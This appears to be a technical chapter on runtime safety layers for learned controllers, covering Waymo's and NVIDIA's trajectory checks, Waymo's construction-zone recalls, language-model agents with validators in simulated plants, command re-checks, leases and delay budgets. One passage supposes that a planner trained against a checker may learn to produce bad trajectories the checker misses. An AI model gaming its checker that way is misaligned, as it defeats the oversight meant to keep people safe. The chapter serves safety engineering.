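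Perception Simplex is particularly prone to false alarms because its safety layer brakes whenever the lidar detects an object in the car's path that the network does not. The network may have missed a real obstacle, or the lidar detection may be false. The guarantee does not cover how often false detections occur. In one simulated drive past an obstacle in the next lane, false detections caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's speed. A single drive cannot show how often a following driver would face a sudden stop.

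The lane link reduces unnecessary braking by ignoring some detections, so it can also ignore a real obstacle. Another remedy is to brake only if an object appears in two successive scans. This removes ghosts that last for a single scan and needs no information from the network, but it delays every real stop by one scan period, which lowers the car's maximum safe speed.

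## Trajectory checks in commercial driverless cars

The Illinois group tested Perception Simplex in simulators. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also puts a separate check below the learned software in its cars, which drive on public roads. That check judges the planned trajectory, meaning the car's planned path and its speed along it. The chip-maker NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs a second, conventional driving system beside its learned one. Both companies have published outlines of these designs, but not the details an outside engineer would need to assess them.

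### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a large neural network with two input stages. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. The other, a vision-language model, uses general knowledge to interpret images, including rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are still clear. A third stage uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories. The full network is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. On board, a "separate and rigorous" validation layer verifies the smaller network's trajectories.

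A second post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), says that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer AI-based and lists reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" among its techniques.

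Neither post explains what the car does after the check rejects a trajectory. The car might request another, continue with an earlier one as in Black-Box Simplex, or brake to a stop. The posts also omit the check's running time and its rates of false alarms and missed hazards. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so a layer that must check every trajectory presumably doesn't wait for their output.

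It is also unclear how independent the layer is. The August post calls it independent, but the December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the network that generates the trajectories. The December post also says that this network's explicit list of objects and road features makes onboard validation possible. If the layer relies on this list, it will miss the same obstacles as the planner. Waymo does not say whether the layer has any perception of its own.

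Waymo defends the layer by arguing that an "end-to-end" system, a single network running from sensors to steering, could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which Waymo operates. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, makes this claim in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* but gives no figures. The claim favours Waymo over rivals such as Tesla and Wayve, which are building end-to-end systems.

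### What a learned checker gains and loses

Checking some limits requires no machine learning. A car that takes a curve of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 25 metres per second on a 100-metre curve, this is 6.25 metres per second squared, which good tyres can manage on dry asphalt but perhaps not in the wet. A few lines of code can check whether the tyres can provide the required acceleration, and an engineer can verify that code, but it needs an estimate of how slippery the road is.

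Traffic law is harder to reduce to formulas. For example, cars must not enter a closed lane, but a road crew can close one with cones, barrels, an illuminated arrow or a parked police car, and nobody can list every arrangement in advance. A learned checker can generalise from examples to new closures. A checker without learned parts would probably miss many violations of such rules or stop the car far too often.

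The drawback of a learned checker is that nobody can prove it correct. Simplex allows an unverified controller at the top because engineers have verified the parts below it. If the validator is also a neural network, its developers may have only test results to offer for both the validator and the planner.

A learned checker may still be easier to trust than a learned planner, because it only has to accept or reject one trajectory, while the planner has to find a good one among countless possibilities. Developers can also tune the checker to reject doubtful trajectories. This advantage holds for collisions and tyre grip but disappears when the difficulty lies in understanding the scene. For example, working out whether a row of cones closes a lane is no easier for a checker than for a planner.

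False rejections also limit how strict the checker can be. Suppose a car proposes ten trajectories a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car would have one false rejection about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 4,488 cars would have about 160 an hour if all of them were driving. Successive trajectories are nearly identical, so the errors would come in bursts and the number of separate incidents would be lower. Even so, a company with thousands of cars has a strong incentive to make its checker lenient.

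Repeated proposals create the opposite risk. If a checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad trajectories and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten bad proposals is nearly 10 per cent. Training can have a similar effect, since a planner rewarded for satisfying a checker may learn to produce the kinds of bad trajectory that the checker misses. Waymo trains its planner with a "Critic", a model that grades driving and is built from the same underlying network as the planner. The company does not say whether it also uses the validation layer in training.

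Letting the learned part of a checker add restrictions but never remove them would limit the damage from its errors. Fixed code would test every trajectory for collisions and physical limits, and the network could also declare a lane closed. If the network missed a closure, the fixed checks would still protect the car, and if it wrongly reported one, the car would slow down or stop unnecessarily. The lane link in Synergistic Simplex instead lets a network's output cancel braking. Waymo mentions hard constraints, which would fit a design that only adds restrictions, but it has not said in its posts how it divides the work between the learned and fixed parts.

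### NVIDIA's two driving systems

In a brochure on its Halos safety programme, NVIDIA (2025) includes a diagram of an end-to-end (E2E) model beside a "modular stack", which has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. In the diagram, the car's control system receives either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan". There are also boxes for "anomalies and uncertainty" and "safety guardrails", but the brochure does not explain them.

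DRIVE AV, the software in the CLA, follows this pattern. NVIDIA says the end-to-end system does the core driving, while a classical system runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the classical system's perception and planning "safety-certified". Certification is evidence of careful development but does not prove that the software will recognise every obstacle or plan well in every scene.

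These documents do not give the rule for choosing between the two plans. They do not specify how the software measures a plan's safety, how much uncertainty triggers the fallback, or how often the car uses it. They also give no time limit for the choice and do not explain what happens if one plan arrives late.

*Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Robohorizon's second-hand account of a demonstration, reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, which NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq says is usually the AI's. The brochure's diagram suggests that the car uses the classical plan only if the end-to-end plan fails validation. In the demonstration, the car seems to compare the two plans without favoring either, and the two rules can fail in different ways.

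Competition between plans can let one system's mistake override a correct plan from the preferred system. For example, the end-to-end model may detect cones and plan to slow down, while the classical system misses them and plans to continue at speed. If the software scores both plans against the classical system's list of objects, the faster plan looks just as safe and more comfortable, so the software chooses it. A planner that has missed a hazard tends to produce the plan that looks better. Under a fallback rule, the car would follow the end-to-end plan unless the software rejected it for another reason.

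Robohorizon also reports that everything runs on one chip and that the car has no lidar. If so, the two driving systems would depend on many of the same sensors, and both would fail if the chip failed, like the two operating systems on the pendulum's chip. Unlike a driverless taxi, the CLA has a person behind the wheel who must supervise the system and take over when necessary, much as the safety pilot does in the X-62A, because NVIDIA classes the system as Level 2++, a form of driver assistance.

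### One planner with a validator, or two with an arbiter

A validator alone can reject a trajectory but can't replace it. The car then needs a fallback, and the simplest one, braking to a stop, is dangerous in the middle of a freeway. A second planner has an alternative ready, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. But it is a complete driving system, far larger than the backup controllers on the pendulum and the microgrid, and its developers must update it for every new road and rule.

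NVIDIA's second planner provides a ready alternative, but when the two plans differ, a majority vote cannot determine which is right. The arbiter, the component that chooses between them, therefore needs its own reliable way to judge a plan, which is the same task that Waymo gives its validator.

Both designs need to reject an unsafe trajectory while a safe alternative still exists. For example, a check may let a car pull out to overtake a lorry on a two-lane road because the trajectory is clear of collisions for the next few seconds. If the next trajectory fails the check when the car is alongside the lorry, braking may leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic, and a classical planner may have no good option either. A Simplex check would test, before the car pulled out, whether the backup could still bring it to safety from alongside the lorry. Neither company says whether its check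 does this.

Two planners can also cause chatter. If one plans to pass a double-parked van and the other plans to wait behind it, an arbiter that chooses again in every period may alternate between them and leave the car halfway into the next lane. NVIDIA's documents mention no rule, such as the pendulum's two thresholds, that would prevent this.

### Between the cones

Incidents in 2026 show how hard traffic rules are for driverless cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction.

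The lidar check in Perception Simplex could detect two cones and still let the car drive between them, because the gap is empty. To reject that path, a checker must account for what the cones mean.

The filing says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone in the May events "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. These causes call for different remedies. A checker cannot apply a closure rule if it has no data about the closure, so the first cause calls for better recognition, preferably from a source that the planner does not use.

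A trajectory checker needs to rank its rules, even the hard constraints. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second finds a stopped vehicle in its lane, and the lane beside it is empty but closed off with cones. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 42 metres to stop. If the vehicle is 50 metres away, the car should brake and stay out of the closed lane. If the vehicle is 35 metres away, braking cannot prevent a collision, and crossing the line of cones may be the least bad choice. A checker that treated avoiding collisions and staying out of closed lanes as equally absolute would reject every trajectory in the 35-metre case.

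The filing does not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer accepted these paths or rejected them when no better path was available.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to make this happen less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

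On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the department also cited a car that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles as they held back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. The interim remedy follows the principle in ASTM F3269 that a system should not operate where its protections do not work.

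Other recalls involve different failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detect a flooded lane that may be impassable but, on faster roads, may slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy for the school bus recall failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo had deployed it.

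The same article describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Such directions still apply when the officer is out of sight. A checker that compares each trajectory only with the present scene would stop enforcing them, so it must also store earlier directions and detect when they no longer apply.

### What the crash figures measure

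Waymo's main evidence for safety is its crash record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap varied by city, with a crash rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

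This is good evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they operate. But the figures measure the planner, validator, sensors, maps and remote staff together. If P is the crash rate the cars would have without the validator, and c is the share of those crashes that the validator prevents, the observed rate is

P(1 − c)

A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles could come from a planner that would crash 1.28 times with a validator that prevents none, or from one that would crash 12.8 times with a validator that prevents nine crashes in ten. If unnecessary braking by the validator caused more crashes than the validator prevented, c would be negative. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted by Sataua, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so a record built up over years may not describe the current version.

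Crash figures also leave out traffic violations that cause no immediate harm. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in October and November when its cars entered closed lanes, so these incidents do not raise its crash rate, even though driving at speed near road workers is dangerous.

A direct comparison of cars with and without the validator would be impractical. If the validator prevented one crash in ten, a trial at the crash rates in the independent study would need about a billion miles of driving in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also put passengers in cars without the check. A better method would be to replay rejected trajectories in a simulator and count how many would have ended in a crash, then examine a sample of accepted trajectories for hazards the validator missed. Waymo has the driving logs and simulator to do this,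 but its two posts do not report how many trajectories the validator has rejected.

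## Language models that propose actions in industrial plants

Some faults in a chemical plant develop slowly enough to leave tens of seconds for a decision, which gives a large language model time to propose a remedy and, if a validator rejects it, to try again. A driverless car, by contrast, has a fraction of a second to accept or reject a trajectory. So far, researchers have tested these language-model systems mainly on simulated plants.

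### The layers a plant already has

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, use the example of a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Suppose deposits build up on its cooling surfaces. A typical plant responds in layers:

- Regulatory control acts first. Simple automatic loops hold the temperature, liquid level and inflow at chosen values, called setpoints. As the cooling gets worse, the temperature loop opens the cooling valve further.
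- Alarms call in a person. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature rises and an alarm sounds. The operator has to find the cause, and might reduce the inflow so that the reaction produces less heat.
- Interlocks are fixed rules that block or force an action. One might close the feed valve at a set temperature, whatever the operator has commanded.
- Emergency shutdown brings the plant to a safe state if the other layers fail. It usually has its own sensors and its own hard-wired or certified logic.

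Engineers design a plant's automatic control and safety systems for faults they can anticipate. Operators handle the rest by combining alarms with drawings, procedures and experience. A language model can read much of the same material, so Vyas and colleagues give it part of the operator's job. It can propose new setpoints or a different operating mode, but the regulatory loops, interlocks and shutdown system remain unchanged.

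In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI with computers that control physical equipment. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also states that people remain responsible for safety and that any process that uses AI needs a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

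The tutorial's design is compatible with this advice as long as the validator and the shutdown system make the safety decisions. It would stop being compatible if engineers relaxed an interlock because the model usually kept the plant away from the limit. CISA also prefers plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. The design conflicts with this recommendation because a model that changes setpoints needs some path back into that network.

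### Propose, validate, retry

The loop in the tutorial starts when fault-detection software reports a problem. A program then assembles a prompt from the plant's state, the suspected fault and relevant facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database of how the plant's parts connect and what limits apply to them. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects the action, the program adds the reason to the prompt and queries the model again. After a fixed number of failures, an engineered safety response takes over.

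A retry limit alone does not guarantee an answer in time, because one slow reply could use up all the time available. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a time limit to the same kind of loop, and the safety system takes over if the loop has not produced a safe plan by then.

The validator can use rules or a simulation. A rule-based validator checks whether the named valves exist, whether the plant can move from its current operating mode to the proposed one, and whether the valve positions fit that mode. These checks take almost no computing time, so the program can allow many retries. They suit faults that require a different route through the plant, such as pumping through a bypass when the main line is blocked, but they can't show how the plant will respond over time.

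A simulation-based validator copies the plant's state into a digital twin (a running model of the plant), applies the action there and follows the result. It can reject a setpoint that is within its permitted range but that the plant cannot reach. Even a short simulation takes up most of each attempt's time, so the program can allow only a few retries. The response to many faults needs both checks, with rules to check the change of mode and a simulation to check the new setpoints.

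Suppose the fouled reactor produces heat in proportion to its inflow, reaching 500 kilowatts at 100 litres a minute. The cooling can now remove only 400 kilowatts. The model proposes a lower temperature setpoint and leaves the inflow unchanged. A rule-based validator accepts this because the new setpoint is within its range. A simulation shows the temperature still rising with the cooling valve fully open.

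If the validator only labels an action unsafe, the model has to guess what to change. It might try inflows of 95, 90 and 85 litres and run out of retries. A message that the cooling valve is at its limit and 100 kilowatts of heat remain lets the model calculate that the inflow must fall below 80 litres. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend that rejections name the limit, the size of the violation and the actuator involved. They say this makes the loop converge much faster, but give no measurements. They also suggest stopping after repeated failures of the same kind, which show that the model isn't using the feedback.

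In the tutorial, the model and the validator both use the knowledge graph, so they may make the same mistakes. If the graph omits a closed valve, the model may propose a route through that valve and a rule-based validator may accept it. The tutorial calls for people to review the safety-critical entries and describes building the graph as the main cost of deployment.

### A clogged pipe and fifteen actions

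The tutorial does not report results, but members of the same team tested an earlier version of the loop. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, simulated a plant that fills three tanks in turn and empties them into a fourth. They clogged a pipe, and the model had to compensate by raising the pump's power while continuing to operate the valves. They tried two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with three descriptions of the plant:

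| Model | Plant description | Correct actions, of 15 expected | Wrong actions | Missed actions | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain text | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Simulation code | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | State diagram and piping drawing | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Plain text | 13 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simulation code | 12 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | State diagram and piping drawing | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

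Plain text worked best for GPT-4o and also had the shortest prompts. All 11 missed actions involved the pump, the one component that had to compensate for the fault. With so few actions, even a perfect score could still mean a true error rate as high as about 18 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do.

The prototype also departs from its own safety design. In the published framework, a safety system takes over when the retries run out, but the published algorithm sends the latest rejected action to the plant, under the label "force execution". This does no harm in a simulation, but in a real plant it would mean that the validator could delay actions but not block them. The results do not show how many actions passed validation and how many were forced through.

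*OperAItor* (2026) compares two kinds of validator on a simulated chemical process with a reactor and a distillation column. One checks proposals against written operating requirements, and the other uses a digital twin to project their effects over 30 minutes. With a small model, GPT-5 nano, both led to fewer plant stops than a system that checked only whether the command was executable. The set-ups also differed in their planning, feedback and fallback, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of validation. The twin matched the simulated plant exactly, which no twin of a real plant would do. The process clock stopped while the model and the validator worked, so the experiment can't show whether a slow answer would have come too late.

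### When an approved command is out of date

A plant can change between the time a language model chooses an action and the time the action is carried out. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a language model decides to restart a conveyor and pick the next part, assuming that the line is in run mode and the robot's gripper is open. The model takes about a second, and the command may then wait longer for an operator to confirm it, as CISA recommends for critical actions. If someone pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command is still correctly formed but would start the conveyor on a paused line.

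Their program, XAIR, checks the command again just before release:

1. The planner sends the command with the time of the decision, a time limit and its two assumptions.
2. XAIR checks the command's age and compares the assumptions with a central copy of the plant's state. It also records a version number, which goes up whenever one of the two values changes.
3. Just before release, a gateway reads the central copy again. It checks the age, the assumptions and whether the version number is still the same.
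4. The gateway releases the command, and the conveyor's controller carries it out in its next cycle.

If the central copy records the pause before step 3, the gateway blocks the command. The gateway can also use the version number to detect a pause that has already ended. By then the line is running again and both assumptions hold, but someone may have moved a part or reached into the machine while it was stopped.

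On a test system of linked software containers, the first check, the re-check and the release together took about 4.3 milliseconds, very little compared with the one second the model takes. But a change can still arrive between the re-check and the release, which are 1 to 2 milliseconds apart on the test system and about 4 on small embedded boards. The central copy also lags behind the controller, which lengthens the period in which a change can be missed. When the operator paused the line at the controller 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was submitted, at least half the pauses came too late to stop the command. Over a local wireless network, at least half were too late when the operator paused the line after 20 to 40 milliseconds.

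Only the controller can close this gap, because it holds the current state of the line. D'Agati and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. With a local interlock, the controller checks in the cycle that starts the conveyor whether the line is in run mode. With a version-conditional command, it checks whether its own version number still matches the one that came with the command. The container tests gave these results:

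| Last check at the controller | Commands that ran on a paused line | Commands that ran after a pause had ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Local interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The count of 567 failures depends on when the team chose to inject the pauses, so it does not estimate how often such failures would happen in a factory. The zeros follow from the design, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. The team used software controllers throughout, without physical inputs or outputs.

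Version checks can also cancel valid commands. If one version number covers the whole plant, an irrelevant sensor reading can change it between the two checks and cancel the command. For regular updates, the chance of a false cancellation is roughly the update rate multiplied by the time between the checks. An interval of 6 milliseconds would give 12 per cent at 20 updates a second and 60 per cent at 100. The team measured 12 and 64 per cent. When the number covered only the values that the command depended on, unrelated updates did not cancel any commands.

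A fast-changing value needs an even narrower rule. One test command required a pressure to stay below a threshold. The pressure never crossed the threshold, but its constant variation cancelled 37 per cent of valid commands. Counting only changes in whether the condition was true removed these false alarms. However, the central store must then test every registered condition whenever a relevant value changes. With 10,000 conditions, it processed only about 5 to 11 updates a second.

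Nothing should delay a stop command, so XAIR releases ordinary stops without a re-check. It also blocks any earlier command still waiting to go to the same machine. In a test that deliberately delayed the re-check, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after the stop without this block, and none did with it. Emergency stops use a separate safety-rated system and never pass through XAIR.

The benefit of a re-check depends mainly on how long commands wait. In records from one factory, the relevant machine's state changed within a minute in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, unless the decision came at the moment the machine became idle. Within an hour, it changed in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on how the factory scheduled its work. The re-check covers only the assumptions the planner states. When the planner left out the assumption about the line, XAIR released every outdated command until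 the operator made it compulsory.

### Permissions that expire

A re-check before release can't stop a command that is already running. For longer actions, a designer can use a lease, which is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. If the network fails or the program holding the lease crashes, the lease expires without a stop message.

*LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI systems that operate laboratory instruments, uses leases in this way. The AI must renew its lease before it expires or lose access to the instrument, so a crashed program cannot block the instrument indefinitely. An emergency stop works without a lease.

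The equipment must also be able to reject an expired permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that freezes for lack of memory and resumes after its lease has expired, without detecting that another program has taken over. The remedy is to number each lease and have the protected component refuse any command with an old number. LAP uses the same kind of number.

A monitor should renew a pump's permission to run as the last step of each successful check. A renewal from the AI would show only that the AI is still running, and a separate timer would keep sending renewals after the monitor had frozen, so the pump would run unchecked. Suppose the monitor checks the pump every 100 milliseconds, and each successful check renews the permission for 300 milliseconds. If the monitor freezes, the permission expires within 300 milliseconds of the last successful check.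 The pump's controller has to measure the expiry time on its own clock, so that it doesn't need a message from the failed monitor.

With a 110-millisecond lease, the pump would stop sooner after a real failure, but it would also stop whenever a check ran slightly late.

A machine also needs a safe way to stop when its permission ends. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) deals with an excavator whose movements a language model plans. Each permission covers one approved movement and can be used only once. Before releasing the command, a gateway compares the excavator's current position with the approved starting position. A monitor then checks at fixed intervals that the permission is still valid and the machine is following its path. If the permission is withdrawn, a stopping movement must be in place within one monitoring interval plus the time needed to calculate that movement.

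This guarantee holds only if the monitor is running and the program finds an acceptable stop. The program tests each candidate stop at 41 moments, but not between them. Among other things, it checks that the joints stay at least one degree from their limits. If no candidate passes, the time limit no longer applies.

When a language model's permission to set a reactor's inflow expires, the plant should return to setpoints known to be safe or start its normal shutdown sequence. Cutting off the coolant at that moment could be disastrous, because a hot reactor can't stop and hold its state the way an excavator can hold its position.

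### GURU: a hundred simulations before an action

In GURU, a system from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, language models only translate a person's instructions into the system's internal format and help people review evidence. More specialised learned models propose actions. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions.

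Their most demanding application is a small nuclear reactor that would run with a human supervisor at a distance. Rotating control drums regulate its power. One side of each drum reflects neutrons back into the core and another absorbs them, so turning the drums speeds up or slows down the reaction. In the planned system, an action would pass through three stages:

1. A learned model proposes a drum movement and predicts its effect.
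2. A second layer compares predictions with the reactor's actual state and demotes the proposal if the error is too large.
3. A simplified physics model, tested in advance against detailed simulations, runs about 100 variations of the movement. It has a veto if the movement would break a limit on reactivity or fuel temperature, for example, and a high score from the learned model cannot outweigh that veto.

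If the movement fails, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the supervisor. Like Black-Box Simplex, this design checks each action by simulation, but it tests many variations of the action.

Even if the 100 variations were a random sample and all passed, up to 3 per cent of all possible variations could still be unsafe, at 95 per cent confidence. As with the microgrid, a guarantee of safety would have to come from a proven limit on the model's error, which here holds only in certain operating conditions. The description of the gate does not include a running time for the 100 simulations, although some of the reactor's responses take only milliseconds.

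The company has built parts of this system. It ran more than 100,000 simulations of possible reactor designs on the Frontier supercomputer and checked its physics software against published experiments. Its prototype controller uses model predictive control, as the robots that crossed a circle did, and tests thousands of possible drum movements on a simplified reactor model with a single temperature. A separate prototype detects unusual behaviour in reactor data. The company has yet to produce the full reactor model and its certified error limits, and the gate that would reject unsafe movements is still a research target.

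Other GURU applications give indirect evidence about the value of fixed rules. When the team disabled the rules in software that prepares aerodynamic simulations, one measure of quality fell from 98 to 85 per cent. The experiment did not test whether such rules protect a reactor.

In simulations of aircraft teams, the controller weighed the distance between aircraft against other factors, and no rule blocked actions that brought them too close together. As training progressed, the success rate rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Grosvenor and colleagues say the next step is a hard minimum separation that is checked independently.

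## How the delays of stacked checks add up

Every check in a stack takes time, and the plant keeps moving while the check runs. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) ask separately whether the monitor samples the plant often enough to catch a danger in time and whether the backup controller finishes its recovery within a known time. Both answers depend on the total delay from sensor to actuator, which can be far longer than the running time of any single check.

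### The delay budget

A delay budget lists the longest time that each step can take between the moment a danger appears and the moment the plant responds. Suppose a car has one check for obstacles and another for the planned path, and a monitor runs them every 50 milliseconds. With invented figures, the budget might look like this:

| Step | Longest time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Measure the surroundings and process the data | 40 |
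| Wait for the monitor's next cycle | 50 |
| Check for obstacles | 20 |
| Check the planned path | 30 |
| Decide and hand control to the backup | 10 |
| Build up brake pressure | 50 |
| Total | 200 |

If an obstacle appears in the data just after the monitor has read them, the monitor cannot detect it until the next reading, a full period later. The wait averages half a period, but a guarantee has to cover the full period.

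The two checks run one after the other, so their longest times add up to 50 milliseconds. If neither depends on the other's result, they can run at the same time on separate processor cores. The longest delay is then the slower check's 30 milliseconds plus the time to merge the results. If merging takes 2 milliseconds, the total falls by 18 milliseconds to 32. The saving shrinks if the checks compete for memory, as programs on the pendulum's chip could. The system has to wait for both checks before it approves an action, but it can reject one as soon as either check fails.

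Separate clocks can add more delay than the checks themselves. Suppose three layers run every 50 milliseconds and take 5 milliseconds each, and each layer reads its input only at the start of its own cycle. In the worst case, the input reaches each layer just after a cycle starts and waits 50 milliseconds for the next one, so the three layers take 3 × (50 + 5) = 165 milliseconds. If each layer starts as soon as the previous one finishes, only the first has to wait, and the total is 50 + 15 = 65 milliseconds. The hazard analysis of the Have Leash flight test required this kind of coordination, with the filter and the switch sharing a clock.

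Running several copies of a slow check at staggered times produces results more often but does not shorten the delay of each result. Four copies of an 80-millisecond check, started 20 milliseconds apart, deliver a result every 20 milliseconds, but each result is based on the plant's state 80 milliseconds earlier.

### From delay to safety margin

Suppose a measure of safety h, such as the distance a car has left before it must brake, can fall at a rate of up to v. During a total delay of T, h can fall by vT, so the monitor must act while h is still at least vT. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version of this rule, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the plant's fastest rate of change and the length of one time step, much as the microgrid's designers shrank its operating range. A margin based on one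 time step is enough only if the rest of the delay budget fits within that step.

The stopping-distance formula from the Perception Simplex case, vT + v²/(2a), gives these highest safe speeds for 60 metres of clear view and braking at 6 metres per second squared:

| Total delay (seconds) | Highest safe speed (metres per second) | Distance covered before braking (metres) | Braking distance (metres) |
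|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 54.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 1.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 38.5 |

Here, increasing the planned delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds lowers the top speed by only 1.7 metres per second, or about 6 km/h. An unplanned increase of the same size is much worse. If the designer plans for 0.2 seconds but the delay is 0.5, a car travelling at 25.7 metres per second begins to brake 7.7 metres too late and hits the obstacle at 9.6 metres per second (35 km/h).

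The margin must also cover whatever the learned controller does during the delay. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the distance to the obstacle shrinks while the braking distance grows. At a speed of 20 metres per second, h then falls at 30 metres per second instead of 20, and a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up about 6 metres of margin instead of 4.

### Acting while a check is still running

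The layer below can hold a command until the check finishes, or release it at once and withdraw it if the check fails. Holding delays every command, including the great majority that are harmless. Releasing early avoids that delay, but the safety margin must then allow for the effects of an unchecked command until the check finishes. If the check takes a tenth of a second, a car that accelerates from 20 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared during that time needs about a metre more to stop than a car that holds its speed.

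The plant can also follow an approved plan while the next one is being checked, as in Black-Box Simplex. This works only if the approved plan stays valid for longer than the check takes. *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) makes this condition explicit by giving the stored plan a stated period of validity and requiring that a backup command be computed before that period ends.

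A scheduler therefore needs to track how long a certificate will remain valid. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a car whose control law is certified safe for another 19 milliseconds, when a replacement takes 20 milliseconds to compute and verify. A scheduler that checks only whether the certificate is valid now cannot detect that it is already too late to start computing the replacement.

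Malik's solution is to convert the safety margin from metres into seconds. If h cannot fall faster than α(h), the time until it reaches zero is at least

Φ = ∫₀ʰ ds/α(s)

In Malik's example, one car follows another, and h is the part of the gap beyond a safe minimum of 5.55 metres. The gap closes at no more than √(16 + 16h) metres per second, which gives

Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8

With 5 metres to spare, the control law is valid for at least 0.72 seconds. Engineers derive the formula in advance, so the car's computer only has to insert the measured gap into it.

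The scheduler requests a new control law when Φ falls to L + 2Δt. Here L is the longest time needed to generate, transmit, verify and hand over the replacement, and Δt is the time between readings. One Δt covers the delay in noticing that Φ has crossed the threshold. The other gives the scheduler time to start a fallback controller before the current law's validity runs out, if the replacement is late or fails verification. With L = 50 milliseconds and Δt = 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 90 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 40 centimetres of spare gap.

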